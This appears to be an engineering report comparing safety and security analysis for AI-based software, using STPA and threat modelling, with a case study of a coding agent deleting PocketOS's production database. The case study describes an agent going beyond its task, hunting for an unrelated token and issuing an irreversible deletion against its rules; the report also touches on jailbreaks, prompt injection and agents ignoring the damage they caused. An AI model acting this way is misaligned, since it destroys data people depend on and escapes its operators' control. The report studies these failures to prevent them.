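# Safety and security engineering for failures in AI-based software

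## How safety and security engineering define a failure

Safety engineering aims to prevent and contain unintended harm that a system does to people, property or its surroundings. Security engineering aims to protect a system and its assets against deliberate attack. Before they were applied to AI, safety engineers developed their methods on systems such as missiles, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and security engineers developed theirs largely on computers that held military secrets. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, compared the two traditions and found that they had developed different mechanisms and borrowed little from each other.

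AI-based software relies on a learned component for part of its work. This component is a model whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. It may be small, like the pedestrian detector in a delivery robot, or it may be an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as shell commands, databases or machines. Both kinds of system can be attacked, and both can hurt someone even when nobody attacks them. Safety and security engineers describe these events in different terms, which leads them toward different remedies.

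### Faults, failures, hazards and losses

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined terms that they hoped both communities would share. A *failure* is the event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that is wrong and may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

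Rushby describes a system that passes through internal states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ and whose outward behaviour first goes wrong at sₙ. Some condition may have activated a fault much earlier, at sⱼ, so it would often be a mistake to blame sₙ. From sⱼ onward, the system has a latent error that nobody outside can observe. In the delivery robot, a line of code that miscalculates braking distance on slopes is a fault, which stays dormant on flat streets. The first steep hill activates the fault and puts a wrong number in memory, which is an error. When the robot brakes too late, it has failed. Many errors never cause a failure. For example, the program may overwrite the wrong number before using it, or a second sensor may compensate for it.

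Avižienis and colleagues judge correctness by the system's function, meaning what people need it to do. The written specification is only an attempt to describe that function, so a system can do everything its specification requires and still fail, in which case the fault lies in the specification. People may recognise such a fault only from its consequences, and Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable". Specification faults are not rare. Rushby cites Lutz's count of the faults found in integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of the 197 that could have had significant or catastrophic effects on the mission, three were coding errors and the other 194 were problems in the specifications of functions and interfaces.

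Safety engineers start with the *loss*, such as death, injury, property damage or pollution. A loss usually depends on circumstances that the designer does not control, so they focus on the *hazard*, a system state that leads to a loss when combined with unfavourable conditions. In Rushby's example of air traffic control, the loss is a mid-air collision, and whether it happens depends partly on the pilots' skill and alertness. Ground controllers cannot supply these, but they can keep aircraft apart, so the hazard is two aircraft coming closer than, say, two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Risk combines how bad the resulting loss could be with how likely the hazard is to lead to it.

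Making parts fail less often and making a system safe are therefore separate jobs. *Safety*, an online textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University on software with machine-learned parts, illustrates this with an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a pressurised gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does, it may burst at a much higher pressure and cause a worse explosion. A tank with thinner, less reliable walls can be safer if it has a valve that releases gas when the pressure climbs.

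### Assets, vulnerabilities and threats

A security engineer starts from the *asset*, something of value that another person might want to steal, corrupt or disable. An AI system's assets include the model, its training data, the computers it runs on and the functions it performs, according to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025). A *vulnerability* is a weakness in design, implementation or operation that an adversary can exploit. A *threat* is an adversary with a goal and a means of reaching it through such a weakness. Security engineers usually aim to protect confidentiality (no unauthorised disclosure), integrity (no unauthorised change) and availability (access for authorised users).

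The flaw behind a typical break-in is an ordinary programming mistake, such as failing to check the length of an input. Avižienis and colleagues classify this vulnerability as a non-malicious fault inside the system, and the intrusion as a malicious fault that comes from outside and needs the vulnerability to do damage. They note that natural phenomena can also take advantage of a vulnerability, as when radiation "exploits" a lack of shielding. They use these terms more broadly than most security engineers do, and apply "threat" to faults and failures of any origin. In what follows, a threat always involves an adversary.

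### Two ways to tell safety from security

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as concerning unintended harm that arises despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and security as concerning intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations. The other common distinction is the direction of harm. *Safety Versus Security*, a conference paper that discusses the nuclear sector, quotes a formulation in which safety means "the system must not harm the world" and security means "the world must not harm the system".

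For many events the choice of line makes no difference. For others it changes the answer.

| Event | Cause | Harm falls on | Line drawn by intent | Line drawn by direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot's detector misses a pedestrian and the robot hits her | Accident | The world | Safety | Safety |
| A thief copies a company's model | Attack | The system | Security | Security |
| A hacker takes over a car and crashes it into a crowd | Attack | The world | Security | Safety |
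| Lightning destroys a server and its data | Accident | The system | Safety | Security |

If a company's security department handles only malicious damage to the system, and its safety department handles only accidental damage to the world, neither is responsible for the hijacked car or the burnt-out server. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) avoids this gap by treating what needs protection and whether an adversary is involved as separate questions. In its account of cases like the hijacking, an adversary breaks a security property of the system, the system then behaves abnormally, and the resulting harm to people outside it is a safety matter.

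*On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (Burns, McDermid and Dobson, 1992) tied safety to absolute harm and security to relative harm, as *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) reports. It called a service security-critical if the service could cause relative harm but never absolute harm to resources for which its operator is responsible. A crushed hand is absolute harm, while a leaked price list is relative harm because it hurts the firm only because a competitor now has it. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security* (Karanikas, 2018) takes a different criterion from the 1992 article, which is whether anyone intended the bad consequences. The two readings are compatible, since relative harm usually requires a rival who wants the advantage, but they are different tests.

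Industries also disagree about what "safety" and "security" mean. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared how the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications use the words, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. The framework combines two distinctions, malicious versus accidental and system versus environment. Karanikas thinks the distinction between system and environment is the weaker one. Malice can come from inside the system, as when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984. An accident can also both start in the environment and devastate it, as at Fukushima in 2011.

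He keeps intent as a criterion but applies it to the outcome rather than the act, because people often do things on purpose that turn out badly. This correction matters a good deal for AI. Practice does not always follow the rule. For example, the authorities investigated the crash of Germanwings flight 9525 as a safety event, although the co-pilot crashed the plane deliberately.

The same disagreement arises in AI over jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. Critics of jailbreak research point out that a model's instructions for building a bomb are often naive and impractical, so the jailbreak does no harm. Qi and colleagues answer that the developer set out to protect the refusal, so breaking it is a security failure whether or not anyone is harmed. Each side is right under its own definition of failure. Intent can also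 be unclear. Some of the people who sent provocative messages to Microsoft's chatbot Tay after its release in 2016 were only curious or amused, and Qi and colleagues place such users in a grey area between accident and attack.

The phrase "AI safety" is also confusing because many people use it to cover both safety and security. Lin and colleagues trace this usage to the field's beginnings in the 2000s, when its subject was protecting humanity from powerful future systems and the source of the danger seemed secondary. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* still counts malicious use as a safety matter. Some security specialists instead treat AI safety as part of AI security. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both ideas, so *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes separate terms. Qi and colleagues worry that researchers may call for "AI safety" rules that they take to include security,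 and that legislators may read the phrase narrowly and leave the security provisions out.

From here on, this report uses "safety" in the narrower engineering sense, which excludes misuse. It classifies each failure as a safety or security failure by intent, because intent determines which controls will be effective.

### What a checksum can and cannot catch

Lin and colleagues show this with a problem from network engineering. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line, which may flip some of the message's bits. She also sends a checksum S = CRC(*m*), a short number that depends on the whole message. Bob receives a possibly altered message *m′*, computes CRC(*m′*), and accepts the message only if the result equals S. This works very well against noise. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly garbled message has about one chance in 2³², or roughly four billion, of being accepted.

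An attacker on the line, Eve, can defeat the CRC because its formula is public and contains no secret. She writes her own message, computes its checksum and sends both to Bob, whose check passes every time. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), where *k* is a secret key that only Alice and Bob hold. Eve can still alter the message, but without *k* she cannot compute the matching code, so Bob rejects it.

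The same checksum is a sound control against a source of error that does not adapt to it, but nearly worthless against one that does. The difference between failing once in four billion times and failing every time is also why safety engineers tend to reason with probabilities and security engineers with worst cases. The keyed code has limits as well, since it depends on Eve not obtaining the key and Alice sending the right message. If a bug in her payment software writes 10,000 where she wanted 100, either code will confirm that the message arrived intact. Likewise, if an AI agent issues a mistaken command with valid credentials, neither code will catch the mistake.

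Designing for the worst kind of fault can reduce the number of milder faults a system survives. Rushby gives the example of a system with four redundant computers. Designers can arrange them to survive either one *arbitrary* fault, in which a computer may do anything, including sending different answers to different neighbours, or three *crash* faults, in which a computer simply stops. The first arrangement fails if two computers crash, and the second fails if one computer sends contradictory answers, so the designer has to decide which kind of fault to expect.

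Qi and colleagues apply much the same reasoning to language models. Developers train models on human feedback to behave acceptably and filter their inputs and outputs, but attackers get past both measures. Qi and colleagues disagree with some critics' inference that the measures are therefore no good. They argue that the measures do reduce accidental harm and that evaluators should score them separately against accidents and against attacks. They point to image classifiers, where a defence that attackers had already beaten still gave substantial protection against ordinary blur and noise. Their argument seems right, provided nobody presents the score for accidents as if it covered attacks.

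### Harm from parts that have not failed

A *non-adversarial component* is a part that neither aims to cause harm nor tries to defeat the controls around it. The noisy line is a clear example. A non-adversarial component may still fail often and in bizarre ways, as long as nothing directs the failures at the weak points of the controls.

Both halves of the definition are necessary. Avižienis and colleagues class some faults as deliberate but not malicious, such as when an operator knowingly breaks a procedure without realising what damage may follow. The operator means no harm, but a control that depends on the procedure has stopped working. Whether AI agents sometimes resemble this operator is a separate dispute.

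An *emergent failure* is a harmful outcome produced by the interaction of parts that each meet their own specification. Rushby describes one that threatened deep-space probes. The interval between switching on one radio transmitter (the S-band) and another (the X-band) had to be either under 30 seconds or over 6 minutes. Engineers checked the normal command schedule against this rule. The craft also carried a protective schedule, which took over when something went wrong and set up the radios to receive help from Earth. If the protective schedule used the X-band and started a minute or two after the normal schedule had switched on the S-band, the craft would break the rule, even though each schedule could pass its own review.

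In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, such a failure is still caused by a fault in the specification of the whole system, which does not state how the two schedules must behave together. Safety engineers call such properties emergent because inspecting the parts one at a time will not reveal them. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* cites a related idea in ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on the safety of a system's intended function. The standard covers unreasonable risk from limited performance or foreseeable misuse, even where no part of the system has failed.

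### What learned components change

Much of this vocabulary depends on specifications, and learned components do not have complete ones. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, and if somebody could, there would be little reason to train a model. According to *Safety*, developers may be unable to say even what correctness means for such a component. They have only an average, such as the share of test images that the model labels correctly, and a model can miss a pedestrian and still have a very good average. A detector that does so has plainly failed at its function, but there is no complete specification to check it against. This blurs the boundary between a failed part and an emergent failure, which was sharp for the spacecraft. *Safety* advises developers to treat every model as an unreliable component and to design the rest of the system so that its mistakes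 do not lead to losses.

The measurable objective that developers train a model toward can also leave something unspecified, and the model may then learn behavior nobody wanted. Qi and colleagues list this among the usual sources of accidental harm. It corresponds to a specification fault in ordinary software, except that there may be no document in which a reviewer could have spotted the omission.

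Defects in learned components also tend to be numerous and individually rare. Developers of self-driving cars worry about sinkholes, odd junctions and sculptures made of traffic lights, none of which appears often enough in test data to affect overall accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 10,000 separate defects and each one shows up once in 100 million uses. Together they cause a failure about once in every 10,000 uses. Testers who run 10,000 trials can expect to find one defect, and fixing it reduces the failure rate by only a ten-thousandth. A record without failures is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Rushby reports that, for software in general, if testers start with no prior belief about a program and it runs for *n* hours without failing, it has only a 50% chance of running another *n* hours without failing.

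Some of these defects are unavoidable. Researchers would like a model *f* to give the same answer for any two inputs closer together than some small distance ε, so that for all inputs *x* and *x′*, if d(*x*, *x′*) < ε then f(*x*) = f(*x′*). No model that gives more than one answer can satisfy this condition everywhere, because inputs on either side of the boundary where the answer changes can be arbitrarily close together. It is also difficult to choose the distance measure d. A stop sign dimmed by fog and one that somebody has covered with stickers are both close to the original, but by different measures, and a model may read one correctly and misread the other.

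A model's behaviour also changes with context. A model that performed well on its developers' data may do worse in conditions that the data hardly covered, such as fog or images from an ageing camera, a problem known as distribution shift. An agent's context includes the conversation so far, the documents it has read and the tools it can use, and a change in any of them can change what it does with the same instruction. An engineer can move a bolt to a similar bridge and still rely on its known breaking strength, but a model's test results may not hold outside the setting where it was tested, and giving an agent even one more tool creates a new setting.

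## How harm arises with no attacker, and how engineers look for it

An agent, its tools and the online services it calls can each pass inspection and still cause harm when combined. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

### Complexity and tight coupling

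At Three Mile Island, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was closed. Believing the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

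Perrow traced accidents like this to two properties of a system. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. *Tight coupling* means that each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack to stop, wait or try something else. In what he called a system accident, several small failures, each harmless alone, interact in a way nobody anticipated. The operators see readings that fit a familiar but wrong explanation, and they act on it. Because the system is tightly coupled, the damage spreads before they can correct their mistake.

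Perrow called such accidents normal because he believed they were inevitable in any system with both properties. He doubted that extra safety devices would help much, because each one adds new connections, and he concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

Many engineers reject the idea that accidents in complex systems are inevitable. *Beyond Normal Accidents* concedes that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in such a system, but argues that a thorough hazard analysis can still prevent whole classes of accidents. A factory that replaces an explosive solvent with a harmless one does not need to foresee every way a spark could have reached the explosive one. Redundancy, meaning spare parts that take over from broken ones, adds complexity, but designers can also make systems safer by simplifying them, loosening the coupling between parts, or shaping plugs to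 fit only the right socket.

Another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, questioned whether even Three Mile Island was a normal accident. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators had made a similar mistake, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Hopkins attributed the accident to ordinary bad management, which could have been corrected. Other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found organisations that had run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents. A good record does not rule out a disaster next year, as Perrow's defenders can point out, but this defence makes his claim very hard to test because he gave no rate at which normal accidents should happen.

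### Accidents as failures of control

Perrow's system accidents still start with things that break. Nancy Leveson, the safety researcher behind the gas-tank example, developed an accident model that doesn't require anything to break. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) argued that older models concentrate on failure events and simple chains of cause, and so cannot capture the accidents Perrow described. Her alternative, set out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, is based on systems theory and treats safety as a problem of control.

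In this model a *controller*, which may be a person, a program or a whole organisation, keeps a process within safe limits. It issues *control actions*, receives *feedback*, and chooses its actions using a *process model*, its picture of the process's current state. An accident happens when the controllers together do not enforce the limits. One common reason is that the process model is wrong. This is most probably how NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, even though its sensors and software worked as designed. When the legs unfolded, the sensors probably registered the jolt as a touchdown. The software then shut off the engines, as it was meant to do on landing, while the craft was still some 40 metres up.

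The *STPA Primer* calls an emergent failure like this one a component interaction accident, rather than a component failure accident. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Jeffrey Snover argues that only whole systems, not their components, can be safe or unsafe. A model that can only answer "hot dog" or "not a hot dog" will not injure anyone, however badly it performs, but the same model giving diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor present could kill someone. Snover is right that a safety score for a model in isolation means little. He also suggests that work on the model is a distraction, but this does not follow. If thousands of companies connect the same agent to carelessly designed systems, a change in how often it takes drastic steps will affect all of those systems.

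### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live data its customers depended on. Two people with direct knowledge of the incident have published accounts: PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and a Railway employee, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. They agree on most of the sequence of events.

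The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, a virtual disk that held the production data. It searched for the API token it needed, a string of characters that serves as a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single web request containing the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions, carried out the deletion at once, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

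Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the database, as Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported, though many retellings leave this out. The lasting harm was therefore a lot of repair work and an outage, which Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) put at over 30 hours.

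In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, a second-hand account, Smith (2026) writes that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. In both first-hand accounts, the agent used a Railway token. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why that token was so powerful. Crane states that PocketOS had created it only to add and remove web domains, that Railway gave no warning of its wider powers, and that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS had an account-wide one, though he admits that Railway's design steered users towards account-wide tokens.

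Railway's *Public API* documentation describes tokens that work only in one workspace or in one environment of one project, which supports Abdelwahab's claim about environments and resources. Crane's claim about operations also holds up, because none of these tokens is limited to particular commands. If the domains belonged to the live site, as customers' domains usually do, PocketOS would have needed a token for the production environment, and even the narrowest one available might have been able to delete the production volume.

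The two accounts also differ on the backups. Railway's *Backups* documentation page warns that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", and Crane assumed his were gone. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster. Either way, the backups did not help PocketOS during those 30 hours.

Crane then asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed that a deletion in staging would affect only staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume, and had broken the rules in its instructions. This reply is weaker evidence than the "confession" Crane calls it, because a language model asked to explain its action writes a plausible explanation, which may not match what caused the action. The safety rule the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in *git*, a tool that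 tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the agent went against the rule's evident purpose but arguably not its wording.

Almost everything else worked as documented. The token was valid, the API accepted it, and the warning about the backups was in the manual. The incident had both of Perrow's properties, complex interactions and tight coupling. The interactions were complex because a token for web domains turned out to control storage, and the backups were lost along with the disk they copied. The coupling was tight because one request took effect immediately and nobody could undo it.

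Crane wrote that the two vendors had made the event "not only possible but inevitable". Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, similarly said in Latent Space's *Railway*, an interview from May 2026, that if companies let agents act on live systems without safe ways to copy and test them, losing a production database is "not a matter of if, but when". Both claims are conditional, unlike Perrow's. Railway already had a way to loosen the coupling, because customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their minds. After the incident, it applied the same delay to the API.

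It could have done so sooner. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer called antjanlaban reported in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that they had used the same API command to delete the wrong one of two volumes, losing production data. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. The post describes a person's mistake and mentions no agent. Like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, the earlier deletion was a warning about the mechanism that failed in the next accident, which fits Hopkins's view of accidents better than Perrow's.

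In a contrasting case in May, danniel-porto reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (2026) that Railway's own built-in agent had destroyed a database. Railway's support bot pointed out that the user's screenshots showed the changes as "Discarded". The agent had proposed removing the volume, but Railway holds such proposals until a person applies them, and nobody had applied this one.

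### What the incident counts can show

Researchers have begun to collect such events. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined problems that users of coding assistants reported in 13 public code repositories. After removing setup errors, feature requests and bugs with no effect on operations, it confirmed 547 safety issues.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 cases of agents damaging or leaking files. Unwanted writing, such as replacing real content with placeholders, made up 44% of cases, deletion 39% and leaked secrets 17%. Among the cases where the agent's reaction was reported, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, and recognised the harm and apologised in 21%. Among those where the report showed whether the user could recover the data, some or all of it was permanently lost in 40%. The cases include both accidents and exploits, so these percentages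 do not describe attacker-free harm alone.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) also covers both, but records separately who acted and whether anyone was harmed. It counts an agent's reported deletion of a live database on the coding platform Replit in July 2025 as realised harm. It counts an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data only as demonstrated capability, because researchers had shown that it worked but nobody had documented a victim.

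We can't calculate an incident rate from any of these collections, because people report disasters more readily than near misses and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident over the same period. The counts do show that PocketOS was not an isolated case, and that in many cases neither the agent nor the user noticed the damage in time.

### Running STPA on the PocketOS system

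Older methods of hazard analysis mostly look for parts that break. In *fault tree analysis*, an engineer works backwards from a loss to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, the engineer lists the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set both aside for AI agents because they can miss hazards that come from interactions. For example, an engineer listing the ways PocketOS's token could fail would probably have included expiry or rejection, but neither happened.

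Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method built on Leveson's control model. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* introduces it as covering accidents caused by unsafe interactions as well as by failed components. It has four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could cause them. *RL-STPA* (2026) counts writing safety requirements as a fifth. It also notes that STPA is a worst-case method, in which the analyst assumes unfavourable conditions instead of estimating how likely they are.

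For PocketOS, the losses might be these:

- L-1: Rental firms cannot serve their customers.
- L-2: PocketOS permanently loses booking and customer records.
- L-3: Renters' personal data reach people who should not have them.

Three hazards could lead to these losses. H-1 is that production data disappear even though nobody with authority chose to delete them (L-1, L-2). H-2 is that PocketOS has no recent copy of its data that it can restore quickly (L-1, L-2). H-3 is that production data are readable from outside PocketOS (L-3).

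The control structure has four levels. Railway sets the rules for its API, including what each token permits and how long a deletion can be reversed. PocketOS's staff create tokens, write the agent's instructions, give it tasks and can interrupt it. The agent sends commands to the API, which changes the volumes and their backups. Feedback should return up the same path, and drawing the diagram shows where it doesn't. When a customer deleted a volume on the website, Railway queued the deletion and emailed a link for restoring it, but it did neither when the deletion came through the API.

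The analyst then takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example from the PocketOS system |
|---|---|
| A controller does not give an action that safety requires | A developer does not stop the agent while it searches unrelated files for a token |
| A controller gives an action that creates a hazard | The agent requests the deletion of a volume that holds production data |
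| A controller gives an action too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent requests the deletion before it has checked which environments use the volume |
| A controller stops an action too soon or continues it too long | Railway stops keeping the backups as soon as the volume goes |

Some cells stay empty in practice. For instance, a single delete request has no duration, so the last type applies to keeping backups but not to the request.

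Timing deserves more attention with agents than it gets with people. Carlucci and colleagues ran STPA on a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They highlighted a case where the oversight team orders a shutdown only after the agent has done the damage, perhaps because the team is waiting for internal approval or the warning is in a queue. The public documents describe a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. With that delay, a monitor could have detected the nine-second deletion at PocketOS only after it was complete.

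For the last step, take the agent's request to delete the production volume. The analyst looks for reasons why it might happen, and finds several that need no broken part:

- The agent treats the volume as part of staging. The request identifies it only by a string of letters and digits, and nothing in the exchange would expose the error.
- The agent meets an obstacle outside its task, and its instructions do not clearly require it to hand the problem back.
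- Staff leave the token within the agent's reach because they believe that it can only manage domains.

A further scenario explains why the request does so much damage: Railway enforces its waiting period on the website and not in the API.

Reversing each of these gives a constraint. The API must show which environment and which running services depend on a volume before it deletes the volume. The agent must return the task to a person when the repair falls outside that task. A token must permit only the work its owner created it for. Someone other than the agent must approve any deletion of production data. This requires an interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action until stated conditions are met. Every method of deletion must leave time for a person to notice and reverse it, and backups must remain after the volume they copy is deleted.

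Railway's changes in April partly met the last two, since it now delays deleting volumes and backups by default. Whether 48 hours is enough depends on how quickly the customer notices the loss. PocketOS noticed within minutes, but a company that lost its data at 5 p.m. on a Friday and didn't check until Monday morning would be too late.

This analysis is much easier to write after the accident than before it. The destructive command was in Railway's public documentation, so an analyst who listed the agent's possible actions in March should have found it. But nobody at PocketOS knew what the token could do, so an analyst who relied on what the staff believed would have drawn the wrong control structure.

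### A threat model of the same system

Security engineers typically begin with a *threat model*, a structured account of what an adversary might want from a system and how they could get it. Engineers list the assets, adversaries and entry points, trace the routes from entry points to assets, and choose controls to block those routes. Many use Microsoft's STRIDE checklist, whose letters stand for spoofing an identity, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

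PocketOS's assets include renters' personal data, the backups, the tokens and the availability of the service. Its plausible adversaries are a thief who wants to sell the data, an extortionist who threatens to destroy it, and a former contractor with a grudge. They could enter through a stolen laptop, a guessed password, a leaked code repository or a malicious software package. The agent adds another entry point, because anyone who can put text where the agent will read it can try *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in that text for the agent to follow.

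In one route, an extortionist could take the token from a leaked repository and use it to call `volumeDelete`. The agent sent the same request, so both analyses include it, but they differ in what else each one requires.

| Requirement | Reason under STPA | Reason under the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| A token permits only the work it was made for | Limits a mistaken command | Limits what a thief can do with it |
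| Backups survive anything the token can do | A mistake cannot remove both copies | An extortionist cannot remove both copies |
| Deletion stays reversible for a set period | Staff have time to notice | Staff have time to notice |
| The API shows what depends on a volume before deleting it | Corrects a wrong belief | None: the extortionist knows already |
| The agent hands back problems outside its task | Removes a reason for drastic repairs | None |
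| Backups are encrypted | None | A stolen copy is unreadable |
| Staff logins need a second factor | None | A guessed password is not enough |
| Nobody can alter the log of API calls | None | An insider cannot hide what he did |

The division depends partly on how far each analyst goes. Someone who traced L-3 through the control structure might well recommend encryption, and a threat modeller who listed the agent as a possible insider would recommend some of the controls that STPA produced.

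Safety and security engineers both need deletions to be reversible, but security engineers must also ensure that a stolen token cannot shorten the waiting period before a deletion becomes final. The waiting period protects against the agent as long as the agent does not cancel it. The agent had no reason to do so, but an extortionist would. Crane's first demand after the incident was for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Having to type the volume's name would stop a careless human, but both an agent and a thief could easily type it.

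### Extending STPA to attacks

William Young and Nancy Leveson proposed in 2013 that one analysis could serve both safety and security. Their version, STPA-Sec, keeps the losses, the control structure and the four types of unsafe control action, but the analyst also considers whether somebody might cause the unsafe action deliberately. In the PocketOS analysis, an outsider might prompt the agent's request to delete the production volume by planting an instruction in a file that the agent reads, or by altering the feedback so that a production volume appears to belong to staging.

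Young and Leveson argue for this order because defenders who begin with attackers get drawn into tactics, answering one technique after another without settling which outcomes they most need to prevent. The approach also means a company doesn't have to maintain two sets of requirements that may conflict. However, an analyst who knows that feedback could be false still needs to know how people falsify it, which STPA-Sec does not explain. The method is also less suited to preventing leaks than to preventing damage. If someone quietly copies a database, the process it serves keeps running normally, so no control action looks wrong. It helps to follow the data as well as the commands when looking for leaks.

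### From hazard analysis to enforceable rules

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, using three tools that list events, change events and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, the booking clashes with a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting. It then emails the user's colleagues and includes the reason. This disclosure happens without an attacker and with every tool working correctly.

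In the paper's adaptation of STPA, the analyst first lists what each affected person values and restates each value as a loss. Privacy, for example, becomes a leak of private information. The analyst then looks for behaviour that could cause the loss and writes a requirement against it. This procedure is simpler than the handbook's because it omits the control diagram and the four types of unsafe action. The paper focuses mostly on the next step, turning a requirement that a model might or might not follow into a rule that separate software can enforce.

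The calendar agent gets two such rules. The first treats event details as private from anyone not attending, and forbids emails containing data that are private from their recipient. The second requires every change to an event to lead directly to an email to each attendee. Software outside the agent would then sort the possible sequences of tool calls and data into those it always blocks, requires, permits without asking, or permits only if the user confirms. It would ask the user only when a real loss was possible, which matters because people who receive constant requests for approval stop reading them.

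Doshi and colleagues demonstrated this in a formal model, not a working product. They described the tools, messages and privacy labels in Alloy, a specification language, and used the Alloy analyser to check every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the attendees under those rules. The result holds for the modelled tools and for sequences up to that length, and it assumes that the labels are correct.

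The rest of their work is still at the planning stage. They propose software that intercepts real tool calls. They also propose an extension to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, that would require each tool to label its data and capabilities. They have not yet tested the process on a wider range of real tools, and they restrict it to agents with one narrow task because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything.

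The PocketOS case shows how much depends on that restriction. The agent composed a web request and ran it as an ordinary shell command, so there was no call to a tool named "delete volume" for a rule to match. Software that checked only labelled tools would have treated the command as just another use of the shell. The guarantee would therefore cover a coding agent only if the software could also determine what each command would do before it ran.

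### What STPA costs and what it leaves out

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) call the method "systematic, exhaustive, and tedious". The analyst considers every combination of controller, control action and unsafe type, so a system with 20 control actions has 80 combinations. Each real hazard among them then needs its own scenarios and constraints. In their trials, language models drafted lists of 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system.

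This kind of automation shifts work from writing to checking. Tetteh and colleagues warn that tools without safeguards cite safety standards that do not exist and write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Results also depend on the model. When the researchers had their tool analyse its own design, a strong pair of models produced all eight of the rules they were looking for on how to govern such a tool, while a weaker pair produced three.

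Human analysts also differ. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other people working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to open the analyst's judgements to inspection, not remove them. That is a fair defence of the method, but a regulator who receives one company's STPA still cannot tell from it alone what another team would have added.

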